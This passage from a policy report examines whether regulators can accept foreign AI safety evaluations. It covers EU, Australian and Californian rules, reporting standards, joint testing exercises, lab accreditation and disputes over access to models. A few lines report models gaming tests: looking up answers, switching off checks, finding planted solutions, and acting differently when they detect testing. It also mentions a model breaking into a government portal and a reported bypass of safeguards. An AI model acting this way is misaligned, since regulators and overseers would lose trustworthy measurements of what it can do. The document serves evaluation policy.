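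Foreign institutes may have more influence over which risks companies consider. When companies list risks, the code requires them to consider relevant information from the AI Office and from other initiatives that the office has endorsed for this purpose. It gives the international network of AI safety institutes as an example. Suppose the network warned that several new models could help criminals attack water supplies. This provision would require companies preparing a European release to consider the warning only if the AI Office had endorsed the network.

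### How the AI Office plans to score evaluators

The code's conditions on evaluators' qualifications and independence leave room for interpretation, so the AI Office is developing a system to score external evaluators on both. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), published in June, invited experts to discuss the subject at an online workshop. The office planned to choose them for their experience evaluating models, their published work on AI governance, or both. The call did not require them to come from the EU.

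The workshop took place on 15 July with experts from 19 organisations. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October 2026, summarises the AI Office's position. Like the code, it calls for evaluators to have expertise and be independent of the developer, and it does not mention location. The office describes its views as provisional, because methods for testing AI are still developing.

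Participants suggested clearer criteria for financial and management independence. Financial independence may be especially hard to score, since a developer may pay for its own external evaluation. An evaluator that earns most of its income from one developer has a reason to please that developer, wherever the evaluator is based and even if its contract guarantees it full control over its conclusions. If most developers and evaluators are in the same American city, their staff may also have worked together or hope to be hired by each other's organizations. European officials may find it harder to learn of such ties.

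If the AI Office published its scores, a laboratory in Singapore with a high score would have something close to EU accreditation, without an agreement between the EU and Singapore. That would be much quicker to arrange than recognition under Article 39, but less secure for the laboratory, because the office could lower a score without renegotiating a treaty.

No one has yet settled who would grade evaluators who work inside a developer. On 27 November 2026, the European Commission's *Call for participants* invited proposals for a January 2027 workshop on "embedded" evaluations, in which independent evaluators have employee-like access to a developer's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The Commission wants to know whether public grades for these evaluators would be useful and who could award them. It gives a regulator such as the AI Office as an example. Embedded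 evaluators may have to spend months with the developer's staff, so requiring them to be based in Europe would be particularly impractical for laboratories in California.

The EU does have a rule about where some of its own advisers come from. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office on matters such as evaluation methods. According to Zenner (2025), in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, 80% of its members must come from the EU or from Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway or Switzerland. That leaves 12 seats for everyone else. Member states pressed for national quotas when they approved the panel's rules. Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, would have preferred to choose leading researchers regardless of nationality.

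The difference may reflect the two groups' roles, since panel members advise a public authority while external evaluators test for developers. It could also affect a foreign laboratory that wants to do both kinds of work. According to the June call, the workshop's requirements were not meant to cover the panel or the independent experts whom the Commission may appoint to evaluate a model under Article 92. A laboratory that qualifies to test a model for its developer may therefore not qualify to test it for the AI Office.

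### Australia's proposals

Australia may soon have to decide whether to accept foreign evaluations. On 10 November 2026, its government announced that it would introduce mandatory safety rules for companies with the most advanced AI models. An OpenAI model had broken into a government health statistics portal in June, and OpenAI did not tell the government until September, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026).

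Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary of the announcement, lists six proposed duties. Companies would have to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation of their models, report incidents quickly, publish safety frameworks and respond to new standards. A new regulator would enforce these duties and work with Australia's AI Safety Institute. The government did not publish a draft law with the announcement. It has not yet decided what independent evaluation will involve, or how to define the companies and models the law will cover.

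The ministers said the duties would apply to all frontier AI companies "that wish to operate in Australia", according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. This suggests a rule tied to the Australian market, but its reach will depend largely on what "operate" means. A company with a sales office in Sydney would almost certainly be covered. A company that has no staff in the country but lets Australians use its chatbot on servers in Oregon might argue that it does not operate in Australia.

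The government's announcement does not settle whether a foreign evaluation could meet the proposed duty. Officials said Australia's AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent assessments, according to Information Age, a publication of the Australian Computer Society. If the law also assigns this work to the institute, a foreign report could probably only support it. For example, a developer could submit a British evaluation of its model's hacking skills, and the Australian testers could then choose to test something else, but the developer could not require them to accept the British result.

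The Australian parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence has proposed a more open arrangement. According to the summary of its final report in Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), the committee wants evaluators to have employee-like access to a developer's systems and activities, much like the embedded evaluators the EU is considering. It suggests that laboratories training models outside Australia could meet the same requirements through the network of AI safety institutes and related organisations. If parliament adopted this idea, a foreign institute's evaluation could satisfy an Australian legal duty.

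The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it brings together institutes from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US to improve evaluation methods. It was not set up to license evaluators or approve models. It completed its first best-practice guidance in July 2026. Shared guidance would help an Australian regulator understand a foreign report, but membership of the network does not prove that an institute has tested a particular model well.

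Membership also does not give an institute the right to enter a developer's offices. The UK's institute, for example, would need the developer's agreement to place evaluators there. Australia could press the developer to agree by making the institute's access a condition of operating in Australia. The institute could then carry out its evaluation in California, even though neither British nor American law required the developer to admit it.

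China is not a member of the network, so the arrangement would be less convenient for developers there. A Chinese company might have to invite another country's institute or rely on one of the "related organisations", a phrase that could include private evaluators. Either might be difficult if the company or its government did not want to give foreigners employee-like access to its systems.

The law would also have to specify which domestic tests a foreign evaluation could replace. An American institute might test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, but not whether it could break into Australian government websites. A sensible rule would accept the biological tests and leave the Australian institute free to do the rest. The law would also need a rule for cases where two institutes in the network disagree about the same model.

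The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, has called on the government to set clear capability requirements for people who test high-risk models. The government could also make these requirements a condition for accepting foreign testers' work, similar to the EU code's requirement that evaluators be qualified.

The committee also recommends that Australian agencies get early access to frontier models that companies train in Australia. In its October letter to the prime minister, the committee had proposed such access for the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, as a condition of training frontier models in the country, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*. The condition could affect where companies train their models. It would also let Australian agencies test some models before foreign regulators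 had seen them, and other countries would then have to decide whether to rely on the Australian results.

Neither the announcement nor the committee's recommendations change current law. The government said its proposals were in line with the committee's early advice, but it announced them before the final report appeared, so it had not yet responded to the suggestion about offshore laboratories. According to Information Age, the government planned to give more details by the end of 2026 and introduce the standards to parliament in 2027.

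### California and federal rules

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, does not mention foreign evaluations. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer can name a British or Japanese evaluator in these documents. But the law does not require developers to hire an outside evaluator, so California officials do not have to decide whether a foreign one is acceptable.

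California's law allows some federal rules to replace the state's own rules for reporting serious incidents. Developers must normally report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to California's, or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rule instead. California treats the developer as meeting the state's reporting duty as long as it follows that rule, but breaking the federal rule also violates state law. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal rule no longer meets the conditions.

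This resembles an equivalence decision, in which one jurisdiction formally finds that another's rules achieve the same result as its own. But the office can designate only federal rules, and only for reporting incidents. The EU's code of practice gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model works. If such a theft also injured someone, it could be a critical safety incident in California. If it were, the developer would have to report it to California separately, even if it had already reported it to the EU's AI Office within five days, a shorter deadline than California's usual 15.

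A state also has less reason to worry about relying on federal rules than on foreign ones. Californians elect members of Congress but have no vote on rules made in the EU or South Korea, and valid federal law can override state law anyway. California's willingness to rely on federal rules is therefore weak evidence that it would accept a foreign safety evaluation.

### Comparison

| Rule or proposal | Status | Foreign evaluations | Conditions and limits |
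|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems (Article 39) | Law | Accepted on conditions | Requires an agreement with the EU; the foreign body must meet EU requirements or their equivalent |
| EU, external evaluators of general-purpose models with systemic risk (code of practice) | Voluntary code that supports a legal duty | Location not mentioned; foreign evaluators can qualify | Evaluators must be qualified and independent; the AI Office can order its own evaluation |
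| EU, foreign government approval of a general-purpose model (code of practice) | Voluntary code that supports a legal duty | Not mentioned as a substitute | The company must still complete the code's own assessment |
| Australia, government announcement | Proposal without a draft law | Not settled | Officials expect Australia's AI Safety Institute to do the assessments |
| Australia, parliamentary committee | Recommendation | Could be accepted | For models trained offshore, through the network of AI safety institutes and related organisations; details undecided |
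| California, Senate Bill 53 | Law | Not mentioned | No duty to hire an outside evaluator; only federal rules can replace the state's incident reporting |

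## What makes an evaluation usable by a second regulator

Suppose a laboratory in London reports that a Californian company's model solved 20% of a set of hacking tasks. The company sends the report to a regulator in another country, which restricts any model that solves more than 30%. The regulator must know how the laboratory ran the test to tell whether the model exceeds its limit.

In February 2026, members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of AI safety institutes, agreed that a report should let others repeat the evaluation, according to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The American standards agency NIST called this consensus preliminary in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). The network's *Best Practice*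 (2026), published in July, gives more detail for automated tests of what language models can do. Canada's institute wrote a companion piece on reports in general, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which the country's industry ministry, ISED, published.

### What has to accompany a score

The evaluation report must identify the exact version of the model. Developers often change a model without changing its name, so a regulator could otherwise apply a result from March to a model that the developer retrained in May. The report should also name the provider whose servers ran the model. According to the network's *Best Practice*, different providers may offer the same model with materially different capabilities, for example because one has compressed it to save memory. A laboratory that unknowingly tests a weakened copy will underestimate the original model's capabilities.

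The regulator also needs to know what access the testers had. Testers with black-box access can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs, while those with white-box access can also examine its internal workings. Grey-box access falls in between. If the report doesn't state the level of access, the regulator may be reassured by a finding of no hidden behaviour when the testers had no means of detecting it.

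The meaning of a score depends on whether the model's safeguards were on. A model trained to refuse hacking requests might solve 5% of the tasks with safeguards on and 45% with them off. A regulator that sees only the 5% may conclude that the model cannot hack, and would be unprepared if criminals bypassed the safeguards. If it sees only the 45%, it may overestimate what an ordinary customer could do. The network asks evaluators to state which setting they used and describe any attempts to bypass the safeguards.

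The prompts and tools used in testing can make a model's score too low or too high. Without a record of them, a regulator cannot tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or careless testing. The score will be too high if testers keep rewording their prompts until the model does well on particular questions, then report the score on those same questions. As a starting point, the network suggests using 70–80% of the questions to adjust the prompts and tools and keeping the other 20–30% for the final score.

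The number of attempts matters because a model can answer a question differently each time. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. One laboratory might report the average over all attempts, while another might report the share of tasks solved at least once. A regulator that did not know which measure each laboratory used would think they had tested two very different models.

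Even when two laboratories count in the same way, small differences between their scores may be due to chance. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval, which estimates the range of scores the model would get on similar sets of questions, runs from 74% to 89%. Another model that scores 87% may therefore be no better. A regulator that sees only the two scores could approve one model and reject the other because of luck.

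A list of the hazards tested keeps the second regulator from assuming that a hazard the report doesn't mention has been ruled out. A report on hacking and biological weapons provides no evidence about manipulation, and tests in English may reveal little about the model's behaviour in Korean.

Finally, the report should disclose known faults in the test. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes a hacking task whose instructions referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py". The mistake caused four of ten attempts to fail. A regulator unaware of it would attribute those failures to the model and underestimate how dangerous the model is.

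Published results often lack such details. *Evaluation Cards* describes a monitoring tool that covers 101,843 results for 5,816 models and reveals systematic gaps in reporting.

### How a computing budget can change the verdict

The computing budget limits how long a model can work on a task. Testers often set it in tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. In an invented example, the regulator's threshold is 30%, and two laboratories give the same model the same 40 hacking tasks, but one allows ten times as many tokens.

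| Budget per task | Tasks solved | Score | 95% confidence interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 tokens | 8 of 40 | 20% | about 10–35% | Below the threshold |
| 5 million tokens | 18 of 40 | 45% | about 31–60% | Above the threshold |

Both laboratories may have done their work correctly. If the host regulator receives only the 20% result, it will treat the model as safe enough, although the model can do more than twice as well with a larger budget.

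The confidence interval for the smaller budget includes 30%, which gives the regulator some warning. Testing the model on more tasks would remove that warning. If the model solved 32 of 160 tasks, its score would still be 20%, but the interval would narrow to about 15–27%. The regulator would then be more confident in the result without knowing what the model could do with 5 million tokens, because this kind of interval accounts for luck in the choice of tasks but not for the choice of budget.

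The appropriate budget depends on whom the regulator is worried about. If a million tokens cost $10, the smaller budget would cost $5 per task and the larger one $50. A criminal gang could easily afford either, so a regulator concerned about gangs should use the 45% result and ask what happens at $500 per task.

A laboratory can make its report more useful by giving scores for several token budgets, and it does not need to rerun the test for each one. Seah and colleagues set limits of up to 5 million tokens and recorded how many tokens each successful attempt used. They then estimated the score at lower limits by counting only the successes that fit within them. A regulator abroad could use such figures to find the budget at which the model crosses that regulator's threshold.

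More computing does not always help. In the same exercise, the two models tested gained little beyond 1 million tokens. Doubling the token limit hardly improved one model's score, even though it had reached the limit in about 81% of its failed attempts at the harder tasks. It mostly repeated approaches that had already failed. Seah and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models might make better use of the extra tokens.

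### What the joint testing exercises found

The network's joint testing exercises provide practical evidence of what makes results differ. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examine the three exercises that it has published. The last of these had two parts, shown separately here:

| Exercise | Models | Tasks and languages | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|
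| Pilot, 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge, with the last in 14 languages | US, UK and Singapore |
| Multilingual safeguards, 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Harmful requests in ten languages | Singapore; Japan and Australia also ran tests in one language each |
| Agents, fraud and data leaks, 2025 | Two unnamed models | 156 tasks in each of nine languages | Singapore; France and South Korea ran variations |
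| Agents, hacking, 2025 | Two unnamed open models | 119 tasks | UK, EU and Australia |

The pilot mainly gave the institutes practice in working together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, as it was then called, knew the mathematics and reading tests were probably too easy to distinguish between good models. According to a summary by Korea AISI, South Korea's institute, the pilot showed that institutes needed to align their methods.

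In the multilingual exercise, both an AI judge and people from the participating institutes graded each response. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) found that they disagreed on 18.9% of the responses in Japanese and 15.0% of those in Telugu, an Indian language. Often, the AI judge had accepted a response that gave harmful help because it began with a warning. These disagreement rates are larger than the difference between the two tested models, whose shares of acceptable responses were 11.4 percentage points apart. A foreign regulator therefore needs to know who or what graded the answers.

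Local law also affected the results. Canada's institute graded the Cantonese responses with Hong Kong immigrants in Canada in mind. One question was meant to test whether a model would help someone violate the copyright on a work by T. S. Eliot, but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. An answer that fails in one country can be acceptable in another, so a host should check the marking rules as well as the score.

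Japan and Australia repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin with the same settings but in slightly different computing environments, to see whether this affected the results. Singapore also repeated its English tests three times and its Japanese tests twice, and judged the results consistent enough to use a single run for the main analysis. A regulator with a strict threshold would probably want more runs.

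The exercise on fraud and data leaks shows how a good safety score can result from a lack of skill. One model's pass rate on the data-leak tests was eight percentage points higher in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team that studied the Farsi results thought the model was worse at using its tools and following malicious instructions in Farsi. The team expected models to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improved. A host that accepted the Farsi score as evidence of good safeguards could therefore be surprised to find the next version less safe.

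For the hacking tests, the British, European and Australian teams started with the same settings, including ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Each team then changed different settings. Raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, from 0.55 to 1.15 cut Model E's average score on one set of tasks by about 39%. Model F was much less sensitive to temperature, probably because other settings already limited its randomness. Changing the instructions or removing one of the tools had no significant effect on either model. The testers could hardly have predicted these results, which is a good reason to record every setting.

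In their summary of the hacking tests, Seah and colleagues switch the two models, naming Model F as the one whose performance fell. A foreign official who read only the summary would draw the wrong conclusion about both models, and would need the detailed results to notice the mistake.

Faults in the test environment, such as missing files and failed downloads, were also common. A keyword search found signs of them in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. The models could still have solved these tasks in other ways, but the faults may have lowered their scores.

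These exercises are less useful as evidence that one institute can rely on another's results. They compare settings and languages more than laboratories, and the institutes divided much of the work instead of repeating it. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute, for example, wrote fraud tasks and translated material into Kiswahili, but Adan and colleagues found no record of it running a model. The agent exercise also leaves out the models' names, which was reasonable for a study of methods but means that no regulator could use its scores to approve a product.

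### A common format for reports

*The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) proposes that the EU's AI Office require a standard summary in every report on a model with systemic risk. The summary would state the model version, who tested it and with what access, how they drew out its abilities, which statistical methods they used, which hazards they covered and what limits they knew of. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then decide whether the evaluation met its standard without ordering a new one. Christoph argues that without a common format, a company might have to prepare five different packages for five regulators.

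In the earlier example, the host would learn from the form that the London laboratory had used 500,000 tokens per task, but only if the form included the computing budget. Christoph's list includes methods for drawing out abilities, which could cover the budget, but a separate field would make it harder to overlook. The host would still have to decide whether that budget was enough and, if it wasn't, fill the gap in the evidence.

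The EU's format could also make compliance cheaper. Christoph expects developers to adopt it worldwide if that costs less than preparing separate evidence for each country. He acknowledges that countries trying to build their own AI industries may prefer domestic requirements, even expensive ones, because these help build local expertise.

The institutes in the network agree that templates are useful but not on how flexible they should be. A rigid form makes reports easy to compare but may have no place for an unusual result. A form with few required fields lets evaluators leave out inconvenient details. One compromise would be to require the details that apply to almost every test, such as the model version and the number of attempts, and leave room for everything else.

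Some information should go only to officials. ISED separates what evaluators can tell the public, what they can share with trusted bodies such as governments, and what the developer needs to fix its model. Detailed questions about biological weapons could help criminals, and developers could train later models on published test questions, making their scores meaningless. A laboratory could therefore publish the summary and send the sensitive parts to regulators that can protect them.

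Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, have proposed a task force to develop standards for evaluating general-purpose models in the EU. According to Christoph, it would have four aims:

- internal validity, so that the result is correct for the conditions of the test
- external validity, so that it also holds outside the test
- reproducibility, so that another team can obtain the same result
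- portability, so that others can use the evaluation elsewhere

The EU's code of practice already requires the first three, as the network's *Best Practice* points out, so the task force's most useful contribution to recognition would be portability. The task force would also have to find enough qualified evaluators, and the RAND researchers themselves identify a shortage.

### Working conditions for evaluators

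A report can be complete even if the test it describes was rushed. AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, sets minimum conditions for evaluators' work. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, evaluators should at least be able to ask the model whatever they like, and ideally examine its internal workings. They also need enough computing power and time, and the freedom to choose their methods and present their own findings.

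The AEF-1 standard has already exposed one rushed evaluation. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model in five business days before its release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and then got only four days, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. AEF-1 notes that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. A foreign regulator that read SecureBio's disclosure could accept the tests SecureBio completed and ask for the ones it dropped.

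Evaluators under AEF-1 also answer questions about conflicts of interest, which can be hard to avoid in such a small field. METR, another nonprofit evaluator, has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing power gives it a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with people at those companies. A host can still accept METR's work, but it might want a second opinion on a result that favours the developer.

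AEF-1 describes how evaluators should work but not which tests they should use, so a team with 20 days, full access and complete independence can still choose bad tests. The standard also applies to one evaluation at a time, as Adan and colleagues observe, so meeting it does not show whether the evaluator will still have the money and access to test the next version. A regulator that wants to recognise an evaluator's future reports needs evidence about the organisation itself.

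### Whether laboratory accreditation suits AI

Laboratories that test drinking water or electrical goods can already earn the trust of foreign authorities through accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for the competence of testing laboratories. The standard requires a laboratory to be impartial, employ competent staff, check that its methods work, estimate the uncertainty of its results and keep records that would let someone repeat a test. Each accreditation covers only the kinds of test listed in its scope, so accreditation to measure lead in water does not cover tests for bacteria.

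Under a mutual recognition arrangement created by the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation, the member bodies that accredit laboratories review one another and agree to treat each other's accreditations as equivalent to their own. A manufacturer can therefore have a product tested at home and present the report abroad. But the arrangement does not bind regulators, who can still refuse the report.

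Much of this would suit AI evaluation. Rules on impartiality, records and uncertainty do not become outdated when a new model appears. Accredited laboratories also regularly compare their results by testing the same samples. This would be easier with AI models than with water samples, because an organiser could send every laboratory an identical copy of an open-weight model, with the same tasks and settings, and compare the scores. This would provide direct evidence of how much results vary between laboratories, which the joint exercises mostly lack.

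Deciding which tests to accredit is difficult. A laboratory accredited in 2024 for the pilot's mathematics and reading tests would have held a valid certificate for tests that were already too easy. A laboratory that had to wait for a new inspection whenever it changed its methods would either use old tests or work outside its accreditation. NIST, in its *Outline* for a possible standard on AI testing, moved specific methods to an appendix because they were so diverse and some were not yet mature.

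Accreditation bodies have a partial solution called a flexible scope. It lets a laboratory change or add methods of a certain kind without a new inspection, as long as the laboratory checks each one by a procedure that the body has already examined. An AI testing laboratory might have a flexible scope for automated tests of hacking ability. Inspectors would examine how it writes new tasks, looks for faults and decides when a test has become too easy, and the laboratory could then change the tasks every month.

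Even a flexible scope needs some agreement about what counts as good work. The network's *Best Practice* provides this only for automated tests of capability. It leaves out attacks on safeguards, tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, and studies of whether a model helps people do something dangerous. It also excludes tests of agents, which use tools and carry out long tasks, although much of its advice applies to them. The AI Security Institute says the network plans to work on agents next. A regulator could reasonably begin with accreditation for automated tests and judge other evaluations case by case.

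An accredited laboratory has shown that it works carefully, and a foreign regulator could save time by not checking this again for every report. Accreditation would not certify that a model is safe. The UK institute wrote in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that the science was too young for independent evaluations to give confident assurance of a model's safety. That is a good argument against issuing safety certificates for models, but a weaker one against accrediting laboratories.

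### The risk of shared blind spots

Common standards could make evaluations worse if they lead everyone to use the same tests, since similar tests tend to miss the same hazards. Developers could also prepare their models for the expected questions.

Christoph replies that evaluators can report in a common format while using different methods. One laboratory might test for biological risk with written questions, and another by watching volunteers use the model. Both could report the model version, their access to it and the uncertainty in their results in the same way. The regulator could then see that the methods were different and give more weight to the results if they agreed.

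This answers most of the objection, but a form can still influence the work it records. If it lists eight hazards, an evaluator with little time will probably test those eight and not look for a ninth. A field for hazards that the evaluator considered but did not test would help, and so would some time to explore without a fixed plan.

If every laboratory used completely different tests, regulators could not compare one model with another. The network recommends that evaluators always use the same scoring rules when they compare models, but allows them to adapt the instructions to bring out each model's best performance. A regulator could go further and require a small set of common tests, leaving laboratories free to spend most of their time on their own tests.

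### The limits of evaluation science in 2026

Better reports cannot make up for weak tests. According to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current techniques often fail to predict how AI will perform in the real world. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that results mean much outside the test setting. He still thought some findings were valuable, and that there is now fairly strong evidence that current systems do not cheat on tasks in pursuit of long-term goals.

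Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that results vary more when testers move from a single model to a whole system, and then to several agents working together. A foreign report on a model alone may therefore be of little use to a regulator assessing a product that combines the model with other software.

Models can also get high scores without having the skill the test is meant to measure. The network's *Best Practice* warns that they may look up answers online, switch off checks they would otherwise fail, or find solutions left in the test environment. Models may also behave differently when they detect signs of a test, and a model that does not mention the test may still have recognised it.

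Time is also a constraint. Outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release, according to Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do. The UK institute estimated early on that its most thorough tests could take several weeks.

A regulator can rely more on a foreign report that finds a dangerous ability than on one that finds none. If the logs show that a model broke into a test computer without cheating, the model has the skill, wherever the test took place. If the model failed, it may lack the skill, or the testers may have given it too little time, the wrong tools or a computer that did not work.

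## Who can check a foreign evaluation when access to the model is restricted

A regulator may have a legal right to verify a foreign evaluation and still be unable to do so. Suppose the foreign testers write in their report that a model solved 8 of 40 hacking tasks. The regulator could probably tell from the test records whether the model failed the other 32 for lack of skill or because files were missing. If the records have gaps, the testers may remember what went wrong. Someone would have to run the model again to find out what it would do with another tool or more time. A regulator without access to any of the model, the records or the testers can do little more than look for contradictions in the report.

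### Levels of access

An outside evaluator needs access to the model, information about it, and time, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The paper combines model access and information into three levels, AL1 to AL3. The table places these above three weaker positions a foreign regulator may be in.

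| Access | What the regulator can do | What it still cannot learn |
|---|---|---|
| Report only | Look for gaps and contradictions | Whether the test ran as described |
| Report, test records and interviews with the testers | Find faults, scoring errors and unusual settings | How the model behaves in other conditions |
| Released version only | Use the model as a customer would | What the model can do without its safeguards; any danger before release |
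| AL1: black-box access, minimal information | Send the model its own prompts before release, sometimes with safeguards off | What happens inside the model |
| AL2: grey-box access, substantial information | Also see some internal data, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words | How the model responds to retraining |
| AL3: white-box access, comprehensive information | Examine all the internal workings and retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities | Little, if there is enough time |

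Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for significant jumps in ability, and AL3 for models with step-changes in ability or whose release depends on the evaluation's result. The EU's code of practice requires "appropriate" access for external evaluators but doesn't specify what that means in practice, and the three levels are one attempt to do so.

Deep access is of limited use if it is brief. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A regulator checking an old result also needs the version of the model that the first laboratory tested. If the developer has withdrawn that version, nobody can repeat the test.

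### The EU's wait for Claude Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws. About 40 partner organisations and the UK's AI Security Institute received it, according to diena.lt's *„Anthropic“ suteikė ES prieigą prie DI modelio „Mythos“*, but the European Commission did not. By May the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic, while OpenAI had offered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model without being pressed, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*.

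In late May, Anthropic proposed giving Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Anthropic and the EU then negotiated for months over the type and scope of access, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). They also had to settle how much access Anthropic would gain to EU systems through the model, diena.lt reported in June. Anthropic told the Commission that it needed the US government's permission to share Mythos, according to Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos*.

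On 10 September, the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1 nine days earlier, but ENISA was not going to get access to it, so the EU could check claims only about the older version.

The AI Office's power to demand access, which it had held only since August, would have helped little. A model offered only to selected American organisations, as Mythos 5.1 was, probably falls outside the EU's rules. Europe then doesn't have to decide whether to recognise the American tests, but criminals could still use a stolen copy of the model against European hospitals. If the company later launches the model in Europe, the regulator will have to judge those tests with little experience of its own.

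### How the UK lost early access and regained it

The UK institute had better access than the EU, but that access depended on voluntary agreements. Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model that the institute did not get to test before release, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model, but that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

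On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official said the government wanted to review the models and secure US systems before partners received them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

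The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had reversed the decision. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change. He then confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes him as warning that a country that relies on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He did not list all the models, so it is unclear from his statement whether the institute ever received Mythos 5.1.

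In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) put the interruption at 17 days. This matches the time between the two press reports, but the restriction may have begun earlier. They point out that the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model, and only new legislation could change this.

The institute has continued to publish substantial tests since then. On 1 December, it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards off, had taken control of a simulated company network in every completed run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The institute also disclosed that a misconfigured router had given the models a better starting position than intended. A foreign regulator can learn about the router from the report, but someone with access to the model would have to fix the router and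 run the model again to find out how much it mattered.

### The American order of June 2026

The United States had already cut off foreign access by law. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic launched Fable 5 for general customers and Mythos 5 for approved partners. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The order also covered foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff in the United States, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. In its letter to the company, the department threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

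Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality at such short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. On 26 June, the department exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the rule for Mythos 5. According to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026), the department lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June after a review. Fable returned worldwide the next day. The controls had lasted 18 days, according to *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built* (Hogue-Spears).

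Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it believed the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It called the method narrow and said that other public models could find the same minor flaws. The US government, the UK institute, private testers and Anthropic's own teams had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards before the launch. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the problem, but the government gave it only verbal evidence, and outsiders had no good way to judge who was right. As the order was worded, a British official would have needed an American licence to check Anthropic's claim.

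The US government has kept some influence over access since it lifted the order. In August, sources told CNBC that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for their lists of early partners, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The White House said participation was voluntary.

### Deciding without access

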